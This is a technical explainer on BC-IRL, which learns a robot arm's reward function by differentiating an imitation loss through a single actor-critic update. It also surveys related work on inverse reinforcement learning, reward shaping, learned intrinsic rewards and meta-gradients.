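# Learning a reward function by differentiating an imitation loss through one actor-critic update

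## Rewards, policies, critics and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function scores what happens, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A designer usually writes the reward function by hand. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a case in which the designer has a robot arm and 100 recorded reaches by an expert, but no reward function. The arm has seven joints and succeeds if its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of a target point in at most 20 time steps. The target changes from one attempt to the next.

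The method starts with an arbitrary trainable reward function, updates the arm's controller with one reinforcement learning step on that reward, and measures how far the updated controller's actions are from the expert's in the recorded situations. It then differentiates this mismatch through the learning step to find how to change the reward so that the next step brings the controller's actions closer to the expert's.

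A designer could write a workable reward for a plain reach in one line, such as minus the distance to the target, which makes the task a convenient test. The motivation for learning a reward comes from harder tasks. Szot and colleagues give the example of a window-cleaning robot, whose reward would have to cover how to grasp the rag and how to wipe hard enough to remove the dirt without breaking the glass. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the difficulty is specifying exactly how a driver's different goals should trade off.

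### The arm as a decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a horizon $T$ and a reward function. For the arm, a state $s$ can be thought of as the joint positions together with the location of the target. An action $a$ is a set of seven joint velocities, and $T$ is 20. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the arm reached that state.

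The designer of the arm has everything on that list except the reward. A *reward model* $r_\psi(s,a)$, which is a function with trainable parameters $\psi$, typically a neural network, supplies it. Szot and colleagues use a reward model that takes only the state as input.

The arm's controller is a *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ with parameters $\theta$, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the *return* of the trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

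Three further quantities describe how well the arm is doing partway through a reach:

- The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the arm can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$.
- The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the arm first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$.
- The *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. It is positive when $a$ is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

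With a fixed horizon, all three also depend on how many steps remain. The simplest way to handle this is to include the time step in the state.

### How the policy improves

A policy-gradient method improves $\theta$ by small steps in the direction that raises expected return. That direction is

$$g(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_\psi(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

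and the update is $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, g(\theta,\psi)$, with step size $\alpha$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage supplies the sign and the size, so better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less so. The subscript on $A_\psi$ marks the fact that the advantages come from the reward model. They are the only place where $\psi$ enters the update.

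The formula has no term for how changing the policy affects which states the arm visits. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that it doesn't need one. An algorithm can therefore estimate $g$ by running the arm and averaging over the trajectories, without a model of the arm's physics.

For example, suppose that in some state the arm can move only towards the target or away from it, and picks each move with probability 0.5. If the action values are 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, the state value is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Let $\theta$ be a single number, the log-odds of moving towards the target, currently 0. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the move towards the target and −0.5 for the move away, so whichever move the arm tries contributes 0.1 to $g$. With $\alpha = 1$, the update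 raises the log-odds to 0.1 and the probability of moving towards the target from 0.5 to about 0.525.

If the algorithm had used $Q$ instead of the advantage, the two contributions would have been +0.4 and −0.2. Their average is still 0.1, but a single sample can now have the wrong sign. More generally, Sutton and colleagues show that adding any function of the state alone to the action values leaves the expected gradient unchanged, though it can greatly change the noise in the estimate.

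In practice the algorithm has to estimate the advantages too. It can use the rewards that the arm actually collected after each action, which gives the right answer on average but a noisy one, because the effect of one joint movement mixes with the effects of all the movements before and after it. *Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise with a second trained function, the *critic* $V_\phi(s)$, which predicts the return from each state under the current policy and the current reward. (The policy is the "actor".) The simplest actor-critic estimate of the advantage is

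$$\delta_t = r_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

that is, one reward from the reward model, plus the critic's forecast for the next state, minus its forecast for the present one.

Relying on the critic introduces bias. If the critic is wrong, the gradient is wrong on average, and more data will not correct it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias worse than variance, since a biased gradient can lead to a policy that is not even locally optimal. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* they use $\lambda$ to trade off the two in the estimate $\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. At $\lambda = 0$ it reduces to $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving all the rewards collected to the end of the reach minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. So $\lambda$ determines how many of the arm's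 20 rewards enter the estimate directly and how much of the future enters only through the critic's forecast. A designer who only wants a good policy can simply tune $\lambda$. The choice matters more when differentiating the estimate with respect to $\psi$, because $\psi$ appears explicitly in the rewards but not in the forecasts.

The formula for $g$ omits a weight $\gamma^t$ on step $t$ that appears in the exact gradient of the discounted return. Schulman and colleagues leave it out because they take the undiscounted return as the real goal and use $\gamma$ only to reduce noise. The two versions agree at $\gamma = 1$.

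### Copying the expert's actions

The recordings suggest a much simpler plan, which is to skip the reward and train the policy to do what the expert did. This is *behavioural cloning*. It treats the 100 reaches as a set of worked examples, at most 2,000 pairs of a state and the correct action, and fits the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. For continuous actions such as joint velocities the usual measure of misfit is the squared error,

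$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta(s)$ here means the action that the policy outputs in $s$. This is the *imitation loss*. Behavioural cloning lowers it by changing $\theta$ directly. The method of Szot and colleagues uses the same loss to change only $\psi$, and leaves the policy to reinforcement learning.

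The weakness of cloning is that the loss covers only states the expert visited. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes how a robot eventually reaches a state outside its training data, where a wrong action can carry it further from the data and make its next action likely to be worse. Errors can compound this way because the policy's own actions determine its later inputs, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a mistake on one example doesn't affect the next.

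Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make on the order of $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it runs by itself. With $\epsilon$ = 1% and the arm's 20 steps, the arm would average 0.2 mistakes per reach if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, and about 2 if the first mistake ruined every step after it. The bound, $T^2\epsilon$, is 4. An arm that recovers from its mistakes will do better than this worst case, but on some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with $T$.

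Counting mistakes suits discrete choices better than joint velocities, which are never exactly right. The worst case is also harsher for continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that there are systems, even ones in which disturbances die away on their own, where any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error that grows exponentially with the horizon relative to its error on the expert's data. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, and so can cloning from demonstrations that spread widely enough over the states. Changing only the learning algorithm does not avoid it, because the theorem covers every method that learns from the recordings alone, including methods that infer a reward but never run the robot.

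Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in the states it strays into, and retrain on the enlarged data. This requires an expert who is available to answer during training, so it can't be used when there are only 100 recordings to learn from.

### Learning the reward instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the recordings to find a reward function, such that an agent which maximises it behaves like the expert. A policy then comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. Szot and colleagues name two benefits that people hope for. One concerns compounding errors: a policy that learns by acting spends its training in the states its own mistakes lead to, and the reward scores those states as well. (This is also why methods that run the robot during training fall outside the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues, though it does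 not guarantee that they succeed.)

The other hope is that a learned reward will transfer to situations the recordings don't cover. In the recordings, the target always lies within a cube 20 centimetres on each side. If the target is moved 40 centimetres out, the cloned policy has no example to follow. A reward that amounts to "closer to the target is better" still ranks the states correctly, and the arm can train on it afresh, though this takes more trial and error. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

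Whether a *learned* reward deserves that description depends on its values in states that no demonstration reached, and the demonstrations provide little information about those values. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it. Gleave and Toyer point out that some of the candidates lead to different optimal policies only in states the expert never visited. A designer who moves the target needs the reward to be right in those states, so arguing that the reward will transfer requires a further reason to expect the learning method to pick a good candidate.

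Other differences between rewards are harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, though it also scales the advantages and therefore the policy step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a larger harmless family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In *potential-based shaping*, one chooses any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, and the return changes by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the second term cannot favour one policy over another. The first term vanishes over an infinite horizon if $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. In short episodes like the arm's, the potential has to be zero in terminal states to remove it, as *Improving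 the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the target in metres until the last step, when it is zero. Moving from 30 to 20 centimetres away adds 0.1 to the return and moving back subtracts 0.1, so the arm gains nothing by going to and fro. A bonus for each approach with no penalty for retreating would reward it for oscillating. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change except positive rescaling can make some suboptimal policy look best. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged under every policy. With exact advantages, a reward and its shaped version therefore produce the same policy update and the same imitation loss afterwards, so that loss cannot be used to distinguish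 them. With a learned critic this holds only if $V_\phi$ has also shifted by $-\Phi$.

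## Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

Many rewards fit the same recordings, so a method that learns a reward needs some way to score the candidates. Szot and colleagues score each one by the imitation loss of the policy it produces. As an optimisation, this reads

$$\min_\psi\; L(\theta^*(\psi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\psi) \in \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

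where $L$ is the imitation loss and $\theta^*(\psi)$ are the parameters of a policy that is optimal under $r_\psi$. The problem has two levels (hence the usual name, *bilevel*). The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which turns a reward into a policy. The outer level chooses the reward, and $\psi$ affects the outer loss only through the policy.

Taken literally, the formula has a trivial solution in which the reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward achieves the lowest possible loss if ties are broken by choosing the policy with the lowest loss. The inner level therefore needs a rule that picks one policy for each reward.

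Neu and Szepesvári (2012) posed an early version of the problem in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a reissue of an earlier conference paper. They wanted to combine the directness of cloning with the better generalisation of inverse reinforcement learning. Their method solves the task completely for the current reward, then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\kappa Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. Under this rule, a zero reward produces a uniformly random policy, which is a poor match for any expert who consistently prefers certain actions. The method needs known or estimated transition probabilities, and it must solve the task in full for every reward it tries.

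Szot and colleagues instead define the inner level as a fixed number of updates by a particular learner, starting from its current policy. The updated parameters $\theta'$ are then an ordinary function of $\psi$, so ties don't arise. If the reward is zero and the critic predicts zero, the policy and the loss don't change. This takes far less computation than solving the task each time, but the score now depends on the learner's starting policy, step size and critic as well as on the reward.

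### Scoring by separation

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods that Szot and colleagues compare against score the reward more directly. *Maximum-entropy* methods assume that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp R_\psi(\tau)$, where $R_\psi(\tau)$ is its return. They minimise the negative log-probability of the recordings,

$$L_{\text{ME}}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[R_\psi(\tau)\right] + \log Z(\psi), \qquad Z(\psi) = \int \exp R_\psi(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

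The first term falls when the expert's trajectories receive more reward, and the second falls when other trajectories receive less. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the resulting gradient for each state as the expert's visit count minus the expected visit count of a policy trained on the current reward. If the expert spends three steps per reach in some region and the policy spends one, the reward there goes up.

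Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical for a robot arm, so practical methods estimate it from trajectories of the current policy. *Adversarial* inverse reinforcement learning turns the estimate into a contest between the policy and a classifier,

$$D_\psi(s,a) = \frac{\exp r_\psi(s,a)}{\exp r_\psi(s,a) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)},$$

which outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The reward parameters minimise the classification error $-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log D_\psi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log(1 - D_\psi)]$, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier mistakes for the expert's.

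Szot and colleagues object that a reward can separate expert from non-expert behaviour without capturing the task. For example, a reward that is high on the recorded expert states and uniformly low elsewhere separates them very well. But it doesn't guide an arm that starts 40 centimetres from those states, because every small movement there earns the same reward.

The objection describes the algorithms accurately, but the two objectives are closer than it suggests. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the maximum-entropy objective as the log-probability of the expert's actions under the policy that results from the reward, which is an imitation loss. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) explicitly formulates it as a two-level problem. The inner policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), which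 makes the solution unique, and the paper proves that the problem is dual to the maximum-entropy method when the reward is linear in its parameters. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses the same formulation.

In a problem with one state, one step and two actions, separating the expert from the learner is the same as judging the reward by the policy it produces. Let the rewards be $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let the expert always take action 1. The entropy-regularised policy takes action 1 with probability $p = e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. The imitation loss $-\log p$ equals $-r_1 + \log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is $L_{\text{ME}}$. Its derivative with respect to $r_1$ is $p - 1$, the learner's expected count of action 1 minus the expert's.

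So the choice of outer loss can't by itself explain why one method's rewards would generalise better than the other's. For a Gaussian policy with fixed spread, squared error and negative log-probability differ only by constants. Any difference more likely comes from the inner level. The maximum-entropy gradient assumes a policy that has fully adapted to the reward, and practical versions use the current policy instead, whereas Szot and colleagues differentiate through the updates their learner actually makes.

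### A statement of the goal, or an instrument

Tying the score to a particular learner also changes what it means for a reward to be good. A reward can be seen as a description of what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formalises a version of this view, in which a designer has preferences over what happens and gives a separate agent a learning signal that reflects them. Such a reward is correct if it ranks outcomes as the designer does, regardless of which agent learns from it. A reward can also be seen as a tool for making one limited learner behave well, in which case it need not resemble the designer's preferences. The two-level problem measures success in this second sense, but the hope that a learned reward will transfer to new situations relies on the first.

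Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, adopted the second view on purpose. Their *optimal reward framework* starts with an agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of rewards it could use, a distribution $P$ over environments $E$, and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole life history $h$. The optimal reward is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right],$$

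where $\langle A(r),E\rangle$ is the distribution of histories when $A$ learns from $r$ in $E$. The agent never maximises $F$ itself.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and rewards that made avoiding thirst much more attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

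Penalising thirst gives an agent a sensible subgoal, but *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports a stranger result from a foraging experiment. An agent looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when on the same square. It plans with a model that wrongly treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it expects food where it has found food before. The table gives the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

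| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the designer's own reward, the agent got stuck and did much worse than chance. The best reward function mostly rewarded the agent for doing things it had not done lately, which forced it to keep exploring. Potential-based shaping could not have achieved this, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the problem was the policy that was optimal under the agent's faulty model.

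The advantage depends on the agent's limitations. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) repeated the foraging task with the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At depth 0 it acted randomly whatever the reward. From depth 8 it could plan all the way to any worm, and the designer's own reward was optimal. A specially chosen reward helped only between these depths, where it sometimes improved performance as much as two or more extra steps of planning. They conjecture that the benefit generally disappears as agents become less limited. A reward that produces good behaviour in a limited agent may therefore be a poor one for a more capable learner. For example, a planner that could see every worm would presumably waste time if most of its reward still came from novelty.

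### From search to gradients

Singh and colleagues found rewards by testing a grid of candidates. One experiment tested 54,000, each over many simulated lifetimes. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) replaced the grid with an evolutionary search, but each trial still showed only how well a reward did, not how to change it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), computed how to change a reward's parameters to increase the designer's return. They observed that a planning algorithm converts rewards into behaviour, so the reward's parameters are also parameters of the policy. The gradient of the return then splits into two factors: how the return changes with the policy, which standard policy-gradient methods estimate, and how the policy changes with the reward, which they computed by adapting a method from Neu and Szepesvári. They also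 proved that a sufficiently flexible reward can make the planner follow any stochastic policy of its observations, however bad its model of the world. This is useful for control, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence of a meaningful reward, since the reward may simply encode the policy.

In that work the agent plans but does not learn a policy. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010), where "critic" means the reward function itself, considers an agent that learns. The agent uses SARSA, which keeps a table of action values and adjusts one entry after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent is more likely to pick actions with higher values. A change in the reward therefore changes the values, which change the policy, which changes later values, and so on to the end of the agent's life. Dabney and Barto apply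 the chain rule to this whole sequence, working backwards from the last step to the first, as in training a recurrent neural network.

They also suggest an approximation that needs less computation because it goes back only over the last $K$ steps. With $K=1$, it keeps only the direct effects and drops those that pass through earlier learning. They did not test it and left it for future research. The one-step shortcut in Szot and colleagues' method follows the same idea, but its single step is a policy update computed from a whole batch of experience rather than one change to a table.

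Dabney and Barto's simplest test used a grid of three rooms with a fixed goal. They started from random negative rewards, made 25 gradient updates, and evaluated the learned reward over lifetimes of 70,000 steps, averaging 30 runs. It performed as well as the best alternative, which added a shaping term to the goal reward. That term was built from the optimal value function, so computing it required solving the task first.

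Dabney and Barto then used the optimal value function, which scores every state by how promising it is, as the reward. It did no better than the random negative rewards. The agent spent most of its time around a single state that was not the goal, and they conclude that it had found a loop that kept giving it reward. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state beside the goal has value 0.9. With value as the reward, an agent that stays there receives 0.9 on every step without ever reaching the goal. With the shaping term $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, it loses 0.09 per step by staying.

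Mixing even a small share of the value function into a reward can lead to bad behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a three-state problem in which the agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a large prize, then wait a long time before trying again. They prove that if the reward includes any fixed share of the value function, then for a large enough prize and a long enough wait, the optimal policy under the mixed reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The problem arises when the agent can easily revisit valuable states but not the truly rewarding ones.

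Dabney and Barto's gradient also tended to explode or vanish over long lifetimes, and a lifetime in which the agent earned no fitness gave no gradient. In a third environment, where food was hidden in boxes, the learned reward produced slightly more total fitness than the best reward found by exhaustive search (13,833 against 13,374). It did so by making the agent learn very fast for some placements of the boxes and not at all for others, which raised total fitness, the outer objective.

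### A learned bonus for game scores

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks with an algorithm called LIRPG. The agent receives an *extrinsic* reward from the task, such as the change in a game's score, and an *intrinsic* reward $r_\psi$, which is a learned bonus. Each round updates the policy on the sum of the extrinsic reward and $\lambda r_\psi$, where $\lambda$ is a weight, and then changes $\psi$ in the direction that would have made the updated policy earn more extrinsic reward. This requires differentiating through only the latest policy update.

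Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games against an actor-critic agent that learned from the game score alone. They chose games where that agent did well but still had room to improve, and ran each version five times for 50 million steps. The agent with the learned bonus did better on all 15 games, and on nine of them its human-normalised score was better by more than 10%. On 13 of the 15, it also beat an agent that received a constant bonus for staying alive.

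This comparison is somewhat biased towards LIRPG. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another weight, and plotted the best result. They ran the score-only agent only at its default settings, also with five repetitions. The best of up to 24 noisy results tends to look good even if the bonus contributes nothing, so the six games with gains below 10% are weak evidence that the bonus helps.

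The second set of experiments had no such tuning for each task. Five simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) had to learn to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator. To make learning harder, the main comparison delivered the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned bonus clearly helped on four bodies and hurt on Ant.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the learned reward alone, using the task reward only to train $\psi$. Compared with training on both rewards, performance was similar on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. This is the most relevant result for learning a reward from demonstrations, because it shows that a policy can learn a complex skill from a reward that was itself learned through single policy updates. But the reward and policy were trained together throughout,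 so the reward could keep adjusting as the policy changed. The experiment therefore does not show whether a new policy could learn from the finished reward.

Later work has developed the instrumental view in different directions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) judges a reward by the return over the learner's whole lifetime, so the reward can encourage exploration that increases return many episodes later. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and keeps revising the reward to suit the learner's current policy.

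### Expert actions in place of the score

The method of Szot and colleagues has nearly the same structure as LIRPG but replaces the score with the imitation loss, which makes the outer level easier to compute. LIRPG has to estimate the updated policy's score from either a new episode or a reweighted version of the old one, and both estimates are noisy. With the imitation loss, the recordings already contain the expert's actions, so an algorithm can compute the loss and its derivative with respect to $\theta'$ directly, without running the robot again. The outer gradient is also useful when the arm has never reached the target, as long as its actions differ from the expert's.

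However, the outer level now has the same limitation as cloning, because it checks the policy's actions only in the recorded states. If the updated arm drifts off course when it runs by itself and stops 30 centimetres short, a score would reflect the failure, but the imitation loss could be close to zero. Szot and colleagues point out that the inner level does use states from the arm's own exploration, so the reward is trained there too. That training is indirect, though, because the reward in an unrecorded state changes only if it affects an update that alters the policy's actions in recorded states.

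Using an imitation loss as the outer objective also limits the agent to the expert's level, because the loss is lowest when the policy copies the expert's actions, including the poor ones. If the outer objective is a score instead, an agent trained on the learned reward can outperform any human player.

Finally, the designer has no other reward to fall back on. Even when Zheng and colleagues removed the score from the policy's training, they still used it to correct the bonus whenever the policy did badly at the task. For the arm, only the 100 recordings are available to correct $r_\psi$.

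## The chain rule through one policy update

BC-IRL, short for behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning, is the algorithm that Szot and colleagues built on the one-update version of the two-level problem.

### One round of the algorithm

Training starts from an arbitrary reward network, policy network and critic, then repeats the six steps below. The batch sizes are the ones Szot and colleagues used for the arm.

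1. Run the current policy and store the states and actions. One batch has 4,096 time steps, or about 205 reaches.
2. Score every state in the batch with $r_\psi$, and combine the scores with the critic's forecasts to get an advantage $A_t$ for each action.
3. Update the policy with these advantages, which changes its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The critic trains in the same step.
4. Draw 128 state-action pairs from the recordings and compute the updated policy's imitation loss on them.
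5. Differentiate this loss with respect to $\psi$, back through the update in step 3, and move $\psi$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Keep $\theta'$ as the current policy and return to step 1 with the new reward.

The arm practises for a million time steps in total, so the reward changes about 244 times.

The general version of BC-IRL allows $K$ policy updates before each change of the reward. Szot and colleagues use $K=1$. On a simple task, moving a point to the centre of a plane, many values of $K$ worked about equally well, and $K=1$ ran fastest because the program had to track only one update.

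Step 6 keeps the policy from one round to the next so that the small updates add up. If each round started from a new, untrained policy, the arm would still flail after one update, whatever the reward was, and $K$ would have to be large before the imitation loss carried much information about the reward.

*Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) describes a forerunner of this method that plans with a trained dynamics model. It starts with a sequence of robot actions and a learned cost (a reward with the sign reversed), and takes one gradient step on the actions to lower the cost. The dynamics model then predicts where the new actions would lead, and the outer loss is the distance between the predicted path and the demonstrated one. The derivative runs back through the dynamics model and the gradient step to the cost. This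 works from video alone, without a record of the expert's actions, but it needs a good dynamics model. BC-IRL doesn't need one because it differentiates only the formula for the policy update. The arm's physics affects that formula only through the stored states and actions, which are fixed data by then.

### Deriving the gradient

To keep the derivation short, take a single recorded pair, in which the expert chose action $a_E$ in state $s_E$, and use the negative log-probability as the imitation loss. The policy update and the outer loss are

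$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad L = -\log \pi_{\theta'}(a_E \mid s_E),$$

where the sum runs over the batch and $\alpha$ includes any averaging factor. The reward parameters affect $L$ only by changing $\theta'$, so the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

$$\frac{dL}{d\psi} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} L.$$

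The second factor describes how the loss depends on the updated policy. It is $-\nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_E \mid s_E)$.

The first factor describes how the updated policy depends on the reward. The starting parameters $\theta$ and the stored states and actions are fixed numbers at this point, so the only thing in the update that varies with $\psi$ is the advantage:

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \psi} = \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \left(\frac{\partial A_t}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

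Multiplying the two gives the one-step meta-gradient:

$$\frac{dL}{d\psi} = -\alpha \sum_t \Big[\nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_E \mid s_E) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \frac{\partial A_t}{\partial \psi}.$$

The reward update is $\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\, dL/d\psi$. The two minus signs cancel, so $\psi$ moves in the direction that raises $A_t$ wherever the bracket is positive. With many recorded pairs, the first gradient in the bracket becomes an average over them. If the loss is squared error, as in BC-IRL, its negative gradient replaces that first gradient. Zheng and colleagues use the same chain rule for their learned bonus, with the gradient of the game score as the first gradient.

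### Which experiences earn more reward

The bracket is a single number, the inner product of two directions in the space of policy parameters. The first direction makes the expert's action more likely in the recorded state, and the second is the direction the policy moves when it reinforces an action the arm tried. If the two roughly agree, reinforcing the arm's action would also make the expert's action more likely, so the reward changes to raise the advantage of the arm's action. If they point in opposite directions, the reward changes to lower that advantage. If they are at right angles, the experience has no effect on the reward.

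For example, suppose the policy controls one joint, choosing a velocity from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, where $f(s)$ is a list of features of the state. The bracket is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\big(a_E - \mu_{\theta'}(s_E)\big)\,\big(a_t - \mu_\theta(s_t)\big)\,\big(f(s_E)\cdot f(s_t)\big).$$

Suppose the expert turned the joint at 0.5 radians per second where the updated policy would turn it at 0.3. In a state with similar features, where the policy's mean is also 0.3, the arm tries 0.4. The expert's speed is above the updated policy's and the attempt is above the mean, so the reward changes in favour of that attempt. If the arm had tried 0.2, the reward would have changed against it. An attempt at exactly 0.3 would have had no effect, since reinforcing it would not move the mean. Only departures from the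 mean can therefore change the reward, so the policy must keep some randomness.

The same inner product appears when a program learns how to weight its training data. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) trains a small network that assigns a weight to each example, and evaluates the weights by the loss on a separate set of examples after one update. An example's weight tends to go up if its gradient resembles the average gradient on the separate set. A proof in *NoiseRater* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, shows that a small update lowers the loss by $\alpha$ times the weighted sum of inner products, up to terms of order $\alpha^2$. The bracket above compares gradients at two different points, $\theta'$ and $\theta$, but for small $\alpha$ this makes little difference.

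*MetaOPD* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a recent language-model method, is closer to BC-IRL because its learner also trains on its own attempts. A student model writes solutions to problems, a teacher model provides a training signal for every token, and a small network learns how heavily to weight each token. The outer loss is an imitation loss, the negative log-probability of reference solutions after a trial update. Each token's credit is again an inner product of gradients. The weights within one solution must average 1, so a token gains weight only if its credit is above the solution's weighted average. Similarly, raising one action's value lowers the other actions' advantages.

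### Identical states and similar states

The bracket, which depends on the policy's architecture, also determines whether a recorded pair in one state can affect the reward's training through an experience in another.

A lookup-table policy has a separate parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for every action in every state, and a softmax turns each state's parameters into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses policies of this kind. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is zero for every parameter that belongs to another state, so gradients from two different states have an inner product of exactly zero. Only actions that the arm takes in a recorded state can therefore contribute to the reward's gradient. Those actions can still change the reward in later, unrecorded states, because their advantages depend on what follows. But joint positions are continuous, so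 an arm with a lookup table would almost never return to exactly a recorded state, and the reward would receive almost no training signal.

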